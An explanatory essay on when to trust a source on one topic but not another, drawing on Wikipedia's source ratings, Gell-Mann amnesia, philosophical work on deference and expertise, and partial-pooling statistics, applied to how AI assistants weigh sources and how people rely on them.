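# Topic-specific and global trust: how AI assistants should weigh sources and how people should rely on AI

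## Trusting a source on one topic but not another

Global trust means trusting a source equally on everything it publishes. Topic-specific trust means judging how far to trust it separately for each subject, so a reader might believe a music magazine about albums but doubt it about elections. People use both, usually without noticing which, and so does the software that ranks and summarises information for them. Courts and editors have long faced this choice. AI assistants have made it more pressing because they read many sources for users and are themselves a source that users have to judge.

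Wikipedia's handling of the press is a good example. Its volunteer editors constantly argue over whether a newspaper or website is good enough to cite. Since 2018, editors of the English edition have kept a public table of the sources that come up repeatedly, called the perennial sources list, which rates each source and summarizes the debates behind the rating. The ratings run from "Generally reliable" through "No consensus" and "Generally unreliable" to "Deprecated", which in practice means that editors should not cite the source for facts.

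Most sources in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/6*, part of Wikipedia's perennial sources list, get one rating. Editors agreed that the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, for example, is "generally reliable for all purposes". Rolling Stone has three entries. As of mid-2025, its coverage of culture (film, music, entertainment) was rated "Generally reliable", while its coverage of politics and society from 2011 onward was rated "Generally unreliable". Culture Council, a section of the magazine's website whose articles editors regard as self-published, was also rated "Generally unreliable". The ratings therefore depend on the date and the writer as well as the subject. Editors call 2011 an estimate because the magazine's journalism got worse gradually.

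In 2010, Wikipedia's editors judged Fox News politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 they withdrew that rating for politics and science but kept it for other subjects. In 2022 they rated Fox "marginally reliable" on politics and science, which meant it could not be used to support exceptional claims, and by June 2024 the rating for those subjects was "generally unreliable". *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385* (2022), from Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, records the 2022 debate. One participant voted for the lowest of these ratings on politics and science, citing too many errors and too many contradictions of known facts. The editor who closed the debate gave Fox's talk shows less weight as evidence about the news on its website, so even within one company and one subject, someone had to decide which evidence counted toward which rating.

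The reasons for trusting a source on only some topics vary. Rolling Stone's problem was its reporting standards. For the broadcaster Al Arabiya, the problem is the interests of its owner, the Saudi government. In Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors accept Al Arabiya on topics unrelated to that government but treat it as biased on Saudi politics. Sometimes the problem is only that a publication is writing outside its usual subjects. An older version of Wikipedia's reliable sources guideline warns that information a source gives in passing, outside its principal topics, may not be reliable.

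Some editors would go further and give up overall ratings. In a thread from Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, now in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 264* (2019), one of them wrote that there is "no contextless way" to ask whether a source is reliable, only whether it is reliable for some use. This editor thought the source under discussion was very reliable for equations, constants and raw data, but maybe not for other things. Overall ratings are meant to save people from judging a source afresh for each article, and another editor in the thread argued that if people have to do that for this source, it isn't generally reliable.

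Wikipedia editors sometimes refuse to rate a source separately by topic. In 2017 they banned the Daily Mail for most purposes, despite objections that it was reliable on some subjects. In 2023 they deprecated everything from James O'Keefe, best known for the activist group Project Veritas, including any outlets he might found in future, because of a history of deliberate fabrication. Fabrication may justify distrust on more topics than ignorance does.

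### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton thought readers were much too willing to trust a newspaper on one subject after seeing it get another wrong. In a speech, Crichton (2002) called this the Murray Gell-Mann Amnesia effect, after a physicist with whom he had once discussed it. A reader notices that a newspaper story is full of mistakes, and may even reverse cause and effect, because it covers a subject the reader knows well, such as physics for Gell-Mann or show business for Crichton. The reader is exasperated or amused, but then turns to the international news and reads it as if it were more accurate.

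Crichton's view conflicts with Wikipedia's split ratings, which let editors trust Rolling Stone's film coverage despite its failures on politics. He thought a paper's failures on show business should count against its reporting from Palestine. He pointed out that in ordinary life we soon discount everything said by a person who keeps lying or exaggerating, and he could think of no reason except amnesia that we treat the press differently.

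Crichton assumes, without saying so, that whatever caused the errors on the familiar page also affects the unfamiliar one. This is often plausible, because the two pages share editors and deadlines, and perhaps a habit of sending generalists to cover specialist subjects. Wikipedia's editors reason this way about owners. They rate the websites of the media company Red Ventures "Generally unreliable" as a group, from the date it acquired each one, out of concern that the company uses AI-written articles across its sites as a matter of policy. But a paper can also have a weak show-business desk and excellent foreign correspondents, and a reader who knows this can trust its foreign news while still remembering the errors in its show-business coverage.

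Crichton offered no data either. He said at the start that he would speak "without any factual support", as a joke about the speculation he was attacking. His legal parallel is also weak, because *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, which he translated as untruthful in one part, untruthful in all, concerns witnesses who lie, whereas the journalists in his story don't understand the subject.

At least one reader who tried the exercise got a different result. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a blog post, describes a check of popular headlines about research in a field its author knew, and the headlines held up reasonably well. In one case, the press reported the finding correctly while the scientist's own headline was misleading. The strongest effects of gene variants inherited from Neanderthals made people more inclined to be up in the morning, but the scientist's headline suggested that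 the variants kept people up late. This is one person's small sample, and the post offers reasons why it may be unusual: the press seldom covers the field, reporters who do may rely heavily on experts, and there is no politics in it to invite bias. If those reasons are right, accuracy on Neanderthal genes is weak evidence of accuracy on elections.

It is also unclear how common the amnesia is. In surveys, people who perceive more inaccuracy in the news tend to trust the media less, which suggests they don't completely forget the errors they notice. But this correlation doesn't show whether the errors lowered their trust or their distrust made them see errors.

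### Terms

Research on trust depends on several distinctions that ordinary speech blurs.

A source's reliability is the share of its claims on a stated set of questions that are true. If a checker takes 50 statements about tax law from a website and 45 of them are true, the site's reliability on those questions is 90%. Its reliability on other questions may be different. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI errors, cites a study in which only 0.6% of the academic references ChatGPT gave were made up, far fewer than in earlier work. The questions were about science on which there is broad consensus, so there is little reason to expect the same figure on an obscure point of case law.

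Credibility is how reliable someone judges a source to be. Wikipedia's ratings are judgments of this kind, because editors reach them through discussion, citing errors they have found, and don't measure an error rate. A source's credibility can differ from its actual reliability. In a study announced by UC Irvine (2025), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of AI language tools' answers. Adding words that express uncertainty to the answers helped people judge their accuracy better.

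Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Good calibration does not require high reliability. Someone who calls coin tosses with 50% confidence each time will be wrong on half of them and still be perfectly calibrated. Calibration can vary with the question. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, as saying that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web, answer correctly and be rightly confident. The chatbots in the study were overconfident when asked who would win the next Academy Awards or what a hand-drawn picture was meant to show.

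Deference is letting another person's opinion replace or guide one's own. For example, a patient thinks two tablets are safe until a pharmacist tells her the limit is one. If she then believes the limit is one, she has deferred to the pharmacist.

People rely on an AI when they act on its output, whether or not they trust it. For example, a customer relied on Air Canada's chatbot by buying tickets based on its misleading information about bereavement fares, which led to a legal ruling in 2024. People may rely on a tool they distrust because they are in a hurry, or admire one they never use. Experiments usually measure reliance by observing what people do with wrong answers. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes a series of experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, in which participants answered reasoning and knowledge questions with the option of using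 ChatGPT. More than half used it, and they tended to accept its answer even when it was wrong.

Carry-over is a change in trust on one topic caused by evidence from another. Crichton complained, in effect, that newspaper readers show too little of it. Nielsen's 2025 blog post *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* makes the same complaint about AI users, who may catch a chatbot's mistakes on a familiar subject and still believe it about everything else.

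The word "domain" is ambiguous in this literature. In the definition of Gell-Mann amnesia that Nielsen quotes, people read critically "in a domain they are knowledgeable about", meaning a subject. In *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Uses/doc*, the Wikipedia template documentation that supports the list rating outlets by subject, a "domain name" is a web address such as example.com. Papers on expertise often use the first sense and papers on search and retrieval the second, so "domain-level trust" can mean a score for medicine or a score for one website, which are nearly opposite ideas. The plainer words are "topic" for a subject area and "site" for a website or publisher.

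### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions are good, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Those numbers hold what it has learned mixed together, not as separate documents, so the model generally can't trace a piece of information to the article it came from. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives the model documents to work from. When a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, for example, the system turns the question into a search of the web or a private collection, picks out the passages that seem most relevant, and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes an answer from them, often with citations. This can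 go wrong in at least two places: the search can return a bad page, or the model can misreport a good one. If the pages disagree, some part of the system has to give one of them more weight, whether or not anyone designed it to.

### Three options, two uses

Suppose someone has checked 200 claims from a website and found 190 true. Only three of the 200 were about tax law, and just one of those was true. How much should anyone trust the site's next claim about tax law?

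The simplest option is to give the site one overall score. It is right 95% of the time, so it gets 95% on every topic, including tax. This uses all the evidence but ignores the site's poor record on tax. Scoring each topic separately gives the site one in three on tax. That respects the difference between topics, but it rests on only three claims, and any of those results could be a fluke. Partial pooling combines the two approaches, weighting the evidence from each topic by how informative it is. The estimate for tax then falls between 33% and 95%, and moves toward the site's own tax record as more of its tax claims are checked. There are known statistical methods for working out how far it should move. Few studies have compared all three options on the same task, so most of the evidence about them comes from related experiments.

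The problem comes up in two uses. In one, an AI assistant weighs documents. For example, it may have found a journal article, a newspaper story and a forum post about the same medicine, and need a basis for preferring one to another. An assistant that searches the open web can find a vast number of sites, and for most of them nobody has checked more than a few claims on any topic.

When a person decides whether to rely on an AI assistant, the assistant is the source. People may use only one or two assistants but ask them about everything, including subjects on which they couldn't spot a mistake. In *On trusting chatbots* (2024), Magnus reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of difficulty. Better models do not remove this difficulty. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently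 than ever* (2026), obvious errors are easy to catch, but the ones users miss come with plausible citations or appear in mostly correct summaries. If the answers are right often enough, people may stop checking them, even on topics where the AI is weak.

The two uses can also occur together. Someone who relies on a RAG assistant for a tax answer is indirectly relying on how much weight the assistant gave each site it read.

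## What it is to defer to an expert on one topic, and how to tell where the topic ends

Someone who trusts a magazine's opinions on albums but not on elections defers to it on one topic only. Philosophers can define this kind of deference quite precisely, at least for an idealised person who assigns a probability to every claim. They have been less successful at explaining how a non-expert can tell where someone else's expertise ends.

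### Reflection and total trust

The obvious way to defer to a weather forecaster is to copy her probabilities. If she gives rain a 70% chance, you do too. Philosophers call this rule Reflection. Under this rule, your probability for a claim, given that the expert's probability for it is n, should be n.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that Reflection asks too much, because experts can be unsure how good their own opinions are. In one example, either a or b is true. The expert is 70% confident of a if a is true, and 40% confident of a if b is true. Anyone who learns that her figure is 70% should therefore be certain of a. The expert can't be certain, because she isn't sure that 70% is the expert opinion. Reflection therefore fails, but someone who starts at 50-50 would still do well to use her opinions, since she puts more than 50% on whichever possibility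 is true.

New Reflection, an earlier repair, is the rule that you should adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that hers is the expert opinion. Dorst and colleagues think this rule is too weak because it would let you defer to someone who always gives 80% probability to the false one of two possibilities. Once she learned that hers was the expert opinion, she too could work out the truth.

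They propose total trust instead. If you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at or above a threshold, your own estimate should be at or above it too, and the same goes for estimates at or below a threshold. In symbols, E_you(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and threshold t. X might be inches of rain or the profit on an investment. A yes-or-no claim counts as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so an estimate of it is a probability.

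Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust on everything is equivalent to preferring that the expert make any decision for you, using her probabilities and your goals. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. Total trust fails, for example, if you expect a gamble to be worth only $90 even when the expert values it at $100 or more. Given a choice between the gamble and a fixed sum just under $100, she will take the gamble in those cases, but you think the money is better, so you'd rather she didn't choose.

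Few experts deserve total trust on everything. Dorst and colleagues point out that you might defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They therefore restrict total trust to a question, which is a set of mutually exclusive answers, such as the possible amounts of rain tomorrow. You totally trust the forecaster on that question if the threshold rule holds for every quantity that the answer settles. If you'd let her make every decision whose payoffs depend only on the answer, you totally trust her on the question. Dorst and colleagues conjecture the converse but don't prove it.

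Total trust is linked to accuracy for one quantity at a time. It can be proved that you totally trust someone's estimate of a quantity if and only if you expect it to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy (or equally accurate, if you are sure the two estimates are the same). A measure is reasonable if each person expects their own estimate to score better on it than any other fixed number would. You can expect someone to do better than you on squared error, a popular measure, without totally trusting them.

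### Why you might delegate to Alice but not copy her

*Local Trust*, a blog post explaining this work, has a good example of total trust without Reflection. In it, a forecaster called Alice only ever gives four forecasts, and you know how often she gives each one and how often rain follows.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does | Share of all days with this forecast and rain |
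|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% | 1/15 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% | 7/30 |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% | 1/10 |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 12/30, so before hearing a forecast you should be 40% confident of rain. Suppose you learn only that Alice's forecast is at least 75%. She gives such forecasts on 1/15 + 1/3 = 2/5 of days, and on 1/15 + 7/30 = 3/10 of days she gives one and it rains. Dividing 3/10 by 2/5, you should be 75% confident of rain, which just meets the threshold. The other thresholds work too, so you totally trust Alice about rain. But if you learn that her forecast is exactly 75%, you should be only 70% confident, so you don't satisfy Reflection.

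Suppose a ticket costs $72 and pays $100 if it rains. On your own you wouldn't buy it, because you put the chance of rain at 40%, which makes the ticket worth only $40. Alice would buy it whenever she puts the chance at 75% or 100%. On the 75% days, you would lose $2 on average by following her, since the ticket is really worth $70. On the 100% days, you would gain $28. Over all days, letting her decide earns you an average of (1/15 × $28) − (1/3 × $2), or $1.20 a day, compared with nothing if you decide without her. If the ticket cost $20, you would buy it every day, and Alice would save you money by skipping the days when she knows it won't rain. Whatever the price, you should not expect to do worse by letting her decide.

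Alice's forecasts of 100% offset her overconfident ones. If she never said 100%, it would rain after only 70% of her forecasts of at least 75%, and total trust would fail. You could then lose money by letting her buy tickets at $72.

If you can hear the forecast before choosing, it's better still to decide for yourself. You would buy the $72 ticket only when Alice says 100%, and make about $1.87 a day. The gain in accuracy from correcting her forecasts is much smaller. Replacing your 40% with her forecasts gives nearly all the improvement, cutting the expected squared error from 0.240 to 0.1458. Correcting her 75% to 70% cuts it only to 0.1450.

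A commenter on the post observed that you seem to know more about Alice's calibration than she does. The reply was that this is intended, because Alice is an expert on rain and not necessarily on the quality of her own opinions. Your trust in her therefore shouldn't extend to questions about her own forecasts. Suppose the $72 ticket is valid only on days when she says 75%. She'd still want it, but you shouldn't let her decide, because gains on 100% days would no longer make up for the loss. When an expert is certain of her own expertise, totally trusting her on every question, including those about her own forecasts, amounts to Reflection, while totally trusting her only about rain does not.

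### Another meaning of "local"

Dorst and colleagues call trust on one question "local" and trust on everything "global". Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, uses the same words differently. In Gallow's sense, you defer locally if, for every proposition, learning only the expert's probability for it leads you to adopt that probability. You defer globally if learning her whole probability function leads you to adopt it. Both are versions of Reflection, and both apply to every proposition on every topic.

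Global deference in this sense implies local deference, but not the reverse, as a case from Gaifman (1988) shows. There are three possible worlds. In world 1 the expert splits her probability equally between worlds 1 and 2, in world 2 between 2 and 3, and in world 3 between 3 and 1. You give each world one third. Suppose you learn only that the expert gives 50% to "world 1 or world 2". She does so only in worlds 2 and 3, and the claim is true in just the first of these, so your probability for it is also 50%. Your probability also matches hers if you learn what she gives to any other single proposition. But if you learn all her probabilities, you know which world you're in, while she is still only 50% sure.

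Gallow proves that the two kinds of deference differ only for experts like this one, whose opinions form loops of at least three worlds. At each world, the expert gives half the probability to that world and half to the next one in the loop. Your own probabilities must also be equal within each loop. Adding an irrelevant coin toss to Gaifman's case, so that each world splits into a heads version and a tails version, makes local deference impossible. Gallow concludes that philosophers can ignore the difference. That may well be right, but it has no bearing on whether trust in someone on medicine should extend to law.

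### Questions that need two topics

Even when you rightly trust someone on two topics, you may not be able to trust them on a question that needs both. Suppose a company is fighting a patent case. An analyst correctly gives a 50% chance that it will lose, which is a question of law, and a 50% chance that it will go bankrupt this year, which is a question of finance. But the analyst treats the two events as independent, and so puts the chance of both at 25%. You know that the patent is the company's only valuable asset and that the company will go bankrupt if and only if it loses, so the chance of both is 50%.

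You can copy the analyst on both the legal question and the financial question, and you satisfy even Reflection on each. But given that the analyst's probability for both events is 25%, yours is 50%, so total trust fails for the combined question. If a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 when both events happen, the analyst will turn it down and you'd want to buy it. The analyst would also pay $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the company loses the case and survives, which you know can't happen. Checking the analyst's record on law and then on finance wouldn't reveal this mistake, however thorough the check.

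Dorst and colleagues found that you can trust an expert on every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones, and still have reason not to let her take a bet that combines several outcomes. In their example, a gamble gains 29 in one possible world, loses 3 in a second and loses 13 in a third. The expert will expect the gamble to pay off, whichever opinions she turns out to have. You give the three worlds probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so you expect to lose 0.26.

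### Epistemic trespassing

Questions that need two kinds of expertise are common in research. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls them hybridized questions. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than an academic discipline. An expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to evaluate that evidence well. Answering a hybridized question takes evidence or skills, or both, from more than one field.

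Epistemic trespassers are people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they aren't. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace activism and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers tested the doses and found that they didn't. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud, and makers of vitamin C tablets paid for the public campaign. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates finds the same problem in Athenian craftsmen who think that being good at their trades makes them wise about the most important matters as well.

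Pauling's trespass was easy to spot, but Ballantyne thinks less obvious trespassing is widespread, because people who work on hybridized questions often lack expertise in at least one of the relevant fields. Free will used to be a question for philosophers, who relied on thought experiments. Now neuroscientists and psychologists study it too, and most people on either side haven't learned the other's subject. The philosopher Al Mele is an exception, having learned enough of the science to judge what it meant for free will. Ballantyne is fine with people investigating questions outside their field, but he objects to confident opinions about the answers and recommends much more modesty.

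Some philosophers think this is too harsh. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, notes that Gerken and Watson define trespassing simply as crossing a boundary, which makes much of it harmless. Scientists from different fields have to cross boundaries to work together, and there is nothing wrong with questioning a neighbouring field's conclusions. Levy uses the word only for experts who settle a question outside their competence by assessing the evidence themselves. *Friend or Foe?* also argues for a more charitable attitude and for better public education in telling true information from false.

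Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. A common defence of trespassers is that some have the relevant skills and evidence, which Levy and Varley think is true more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think a justified trespasser also needs a good sense of whom to defer to in the new field, and how. I think this is the most useful of the replies because it explains how a clever outsider can understand every paper in a field and still go wrong, since the papers may not show which results the specialists have quietly stopped believing.

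An expert's authority can also cover only part of what looks like a single topic. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, gives the example of an epidemiologist who knows how COVID-19 spreads. That knowledge gives her no special authority on how to weigh the risk of infection against a child's lost schooling, which is partly a question about values. An economist may likewise know which policies maximise GDP without being an expert on whether maximising GDP is the right goal.

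### The novice's problem

It's hard for experts to know their own limits, and harder for a layperson to judge them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should do when two apparent experts disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, so she can't tell which expert is right by looking at the question itself. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

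Goldman defines expertise separately for each topic. An expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the topic than most people do, but must also have a substantial body of true beliefs about it and be able to use them to answer new questions. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence a novice might use to compare two experts: how well each argues against the other, whether other experts agree, how people who assess experts rate them (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

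Levy accepts that these are the right things to look for but doesn't think novices can use them to settle the disputes where they most need help. A novice watching a debate can tell who speaks more smoothly, but that may be a well-prepared industry spokesman rather than a real scientist. Credentials rule out some cranks, but long-running disputes usually have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Climate scientists and their critics accuse each other of being biased by money, and it takes knowledge of the field to see why the accusations aren't equally good.

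Agreement among experts looks more promising, though Goldman warns that extra experts add nothing if they would have agreed with the first one whatever she said. Levy adds that scientists depend on one another all the time, and rightly, and that only someone who knows a field well can tell when they do so too much. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about independence is not always true. Worsnip reports the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's reply that experts check at least some of each other's work, so they almost never just repeat one another. If that is right, a large consensus is still good evidence even when the experts have influenced each other.

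Track records are the most direct evidence of expertise. Goldman points out that a novice can sometimes see whether a prediction came true without understanding how the expert made it, and researchers use the same idea when they score experts on test questions. Levy's example of a mechanic shows how narrow this evidence can be. If your new brake pads work, the mechanic is evidently good at replacing brake pads, but you have almost no evidence about whether the old ones needed replacing.

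Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a television channel will trust the guests it presents as experts. If that initial trust is misplaced, checking credentials more carefully won't help. Levy compares a novice who tries to judge between experts on the merits to an epistemic trespasser, and thinks the novice is at least as unreliable. Even deciding whether an expert has trespassed takes expertise. The physicist William Happer denies that humans are causing climate change. Another philosopher had called this trespassing, but climate science uses a lot of physics, so Happer's being a physicist doesn't settle whether he trespassed. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, treats knowing who the experts are as its own, very specific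 topic of expertise.

Worsnip describes a related dilemma. Experts defined by public status are easy to find but don't always deserve deference, while experts defined by actual reliability deserve it but are hard to find.

I find Levy's argument convincing about disputes like the one over climate change, in which one side has worked hard to look like the other. It is weaker where results are public and nobody is trying to hide them. A person can compare two weather forecasters by writing down their forecasts and checking them against the weather. Levy more or less accepts this, but says that where a track record is easy to read, the dispute will usually be over already. But a person choosing a source for the first time may not know that the record exists. Levy proposes changing people's surroundings, for example by making reliable news sources more prominent, so that the signals people already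 follow point to better sources.

### How much of your own judgment to keep

Once you have accepted someone as an authority on a question, you still have to decide what to do with your own reasons. On the preemption view, you believe what the authority believes, and your own evidence on that question no longer counts. Worsnip traces the idea to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and names Linda Zagzebski, Michael Huemer and Thomas Grundmann among those who apply versions of it to belief. On the total-evidence view, which Lackey defends, expert testimony is evidence to weigh along with everything else you know. It may be so strong that nothing else makes much difference, but your other evidence still counts.

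The main argument for preemption is that it makes people more accurate. Suppose an expert is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, you are right about 60%, and your errors are unrelated. You'll disagree on 42% of questions, and the expert will be right in six out of seven of those. If you overrule her whenever you feel strongly, and your strong opinions are no more accurate than your weak ones, you'll make more mistakes than if you always deferred. Defenders of preemption admit that an ideal thinker could give her own view just the small weight it deserves. But real people tend to be overconfident, so they may do better by giving their own views no weight.

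Lackey objects that preemption leaves people helpless when an expert says something absurd. If a trusted doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you shouldn't do it. A defender of preemption can reply that you should stop treating the doctor as an authority on this question. That seems right, but you need what you already know about pills to reach that conclusion, and that is the kind of evidence you were supposed to set aside. Worsnip thinks the objection has more force against deferring to one expert than against deferring to a broad consensus, since scientific truths can sound absurd too. Worsnip also finds preemption more plausible where a layperson is incompetent to assess the evidence, as most of us are with raw climate data.

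Reflection is roughly preemption applied to probabilities, because you end up with the expert's number whatever you thought before. Total trust leaves room for your own evidence. *Local Trust* gives the example of a doctor who says a treatment has a 70% chance of working. Her figure is better than the one you walked in with, but adjusting it for what you know of your own medical history may improve it further. So total evidence is right in principle. But in the Alice example, correcting her 75% to 70% reduced the squared error by less than 1% and required exact knowledge of her record. Someone with only a hunch that she was overconfident might easily have made her forecasts worse.

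### Can an AI be an authority?

Goldman and Ballantyne were writing about people. Goldman's experts have true beliefs, and Ballantyne's are thinkers with evidence and skills, so to apply either definition to a language model, you would first have to decide whether it believes or thinks anything. Total trust requires only a set of probabilities that you could use to make decisions. Dorst and colleagues count your evidence and the objective chances as "experts", although neither has a mind. An AI that forecasts rain could therefore deserve total trust about rain even if it has no beliefs.

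It's harder to tell where an AI assistant's expertise ends than where a human expert's does. We can see that a chemist who talks about vitamins has left chemistry, but an AI assistant has no single field, and it answers questions about contract law in the same tone as questions about spelling. Goldman's other evidence doesn't help much either, because a model can argue well for almost anything, and two assistants may agree because their developers trained them on much of the same text.

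Levy mentions ChatGPT as a system whose success a novice can observe without understanding how it works, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But the user learns from this only that the program is running, since a fluent answer about drug interactions looks the same to a novice whether it is right or wrong.

A user can still build up a track record for an assistant by asking about things she can check, and that record is good evidence of how reliable it is on questions of the same kind. The patent example suggests being careful about extending that trust to other kinds of questions. An assistant might deserve trust on medicine and on insurance law but combine them badly when someone asks whether a policy covers a particular treatment. To find out whether it combines them well, someone would have to test it on questions that need both.

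## Estimating reliability topic by topic from limited evidence

Most track records are short, and splitting them by topic leaves even less evidence about each topic. Someone who has checked 60 claims from a website has a fair idea of its overall reliability. But if those claims are spread evenly over twelve topics, there are only five per topic, which is too few to tell whether errors on a topic are due to unreliability or chance.

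### When a separate score is worth having

Suppose a source's reliability varies between topics, with variance τ² around its average. If you use the average for every topic, your expected squared error is τ², however many claims you have checked. The source's score on the topic itself has no such bias, but it depends on luck. A claim that is true with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so a score from n claims has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. The separate score is therefore better when

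n > p(1 − p) / τ²

A separate score for a topic can be expected to be more accurate than the source's overall score once the number of checked claims on that topic exceeds the variance of one observation divided by the variance between topics. For a source that is right 70% of the time, the variance of one observation is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If its reliability varies across topics with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance between topics is 0.01 and the threshold is 21 claims. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the threshold is 84.

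This rough rule assumes that you know the overall average exactly and checked a fair sample of claims. It also describes a typical topic, and some topics are far from typical. If a source is right 80% of the time overall but 40% of the time on medicine, just two checked medical claims are, on average, a better guide to medicine than the overall score. But you don't know beforehand which topic is the bad one, and if you search many topics for it, you will also find some that score badly by chance. If a source is right 90% of the time on every topic and you check five claims in each of 20 topics, it will, on average, score 60% or worse on one or two of them.

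### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines a source's overall score with its score on a particular topic. Suppose a source was right on 45 of 50 political claims and 2 of 4 medical ones. Its overall score is 47 out of 54, or 87%, and its medical score is 50%. Partial pooling starts from a prior, which is how reliable you would have expected the source to be on medicine before checking any of its medical claims. Say the prior is centred on 85% and counts as much as ten checked claims, 8.5 of them true. Adding the four real claims makes 10.5 out of 14, so the estimate for medicine is 75%. The same prior barely changes the estimate for politics, which is 53.5 out of 60, or 89%, against a raw score of 90%.

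In general, if the prior has the weight of k observations,

estimate = (n × topic score + k × centre of prior) / (n + k)

The best value of k is roughly the break-even number from the previous rule. The more a source's reliability varies between topics, the lighter its prior should be. A prior with a weight of ten around 85% amounts to assuming that reliability varies between topics with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The table gives the typical error of each method, in percentage points, for a source whose reliability averages 70% and differs by 10 points between topics.

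| Checked claims on the topic | Topic score alone | Overall score | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 21 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 84 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |

With the right prior, partial pooling is more accurate than both alternatives at every sample size, though with five claims it is only slightly better than the overall score. The prior doesn't have to be very exact. With ten checked claims, the best weight gives a typical error of 8.2 points, and using half or double that weight raises the error to 8.7 at most.

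A prior can come from the source's other topics or from similar sources. Suppose you have checked 20 claims on each of ten topics, and the scores average 85% with a standard deviation of 13 points. The variance of the scores is 0.0169, of which luck alone would produce about 0.85 × 0.15 / 20 = 0.0064. The remainder is about 0.0105, so the source's true accuracy varies across topics with a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the prior should count as much as around 11 checked claims. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data. Hierarchical Bayes uses the same model but also treats the centre and spread of the topics as uncertain, which matters when there are only a few topics. Both methods pull each topic's estimate toward the centre, which is called shrinkage.

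Two topics, such as politics and medicine above, are too few to show much about how much topics differ in general, so that prior would have to come mostly from other sources, and it should come from comparable cases. Wikipedia's editors are wary of what a publication says in passing, outside its main topics. If they are right, the prior for a political site's medical claims should be centred lower than the prior for its economic claims.

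### How much should carry over

The same reasoning shows how far evidence on one topic should change your trust on another. Let R1 and R2 be a source's reliability on two topics, with means m1 and m2, standard deviations s1 and s2, and correlation ρ. The correlation is positive if sources that are good on the first topic tend to be good on the second. If the two have a joint normal distribution and you somehow knew R1 exactly, your best estimate of R2 would be

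m2 + ρ × (s2 / s1) × (R1 − m1)

In practice you have only checked some claims on topic 1. Those claims bear on topic 2 only through what they reveal about R1, so you can put your new expected value of R1 into the formula. This gives the carry-over rule:

change in expected R2 = ρ × (s2 / s1) × change in expected R1

Suppose Crichton's newspaper reader has a prior centred on 85%, with a weight of ten, for both show business and foreign news. One false claim about show business lowers the estimate there to 8.5 out of 11, or 77%. If reliability in the two topics has a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard deviations, trust in the foreign news should fall by half as much, to about 81%. If ten out of ten show business claims were false, trust in the foreign news should fall to about 64%. So a reader who trusts the foreign news as much as before is making a mistake, but a small one if they have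 seen only one error.

As long as you are unsure about both topics, zero carry-over is right only if the correlation is zero. Global trust amounts to full carry-over, which is right if the correlation is 1 and the standard deviations are equal. The correlation can also be negative, for example among small publications that can afford good reporters on one subject only by spending less on another.

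Partial pooling toward a source's own average already carries some evidence from one topic to another, since the source's record on political claims helps set the average toward which its estimate for medicine is pulled. If sources differ in overall reliability with variance υ², and each source's reliability by topic varies independently around its own average with variance τ², the correlation between any two topics is υ² / (υ² + τ²). When both standard deviations are 10 percentage points, the correlation is 0.5. The normal model is only an approximation, because reliability can't go below 0% or above 100%, but measuring the correlation is much better than assuming it is 0 or 1. Researchers can measure it for AI models as well as newspapers.

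### Scoring sources without an answer key

In the examples so far, someone had checked the claims. Most sources haven't been checked, but we can still estimate their reliability from how they agree and disagree. Dawid and Skene published the classic method for this in 1979. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) reviews 17 methods, including theirs, for use in crowdsourcing, where many people answer the same questions online, usually for small payments.

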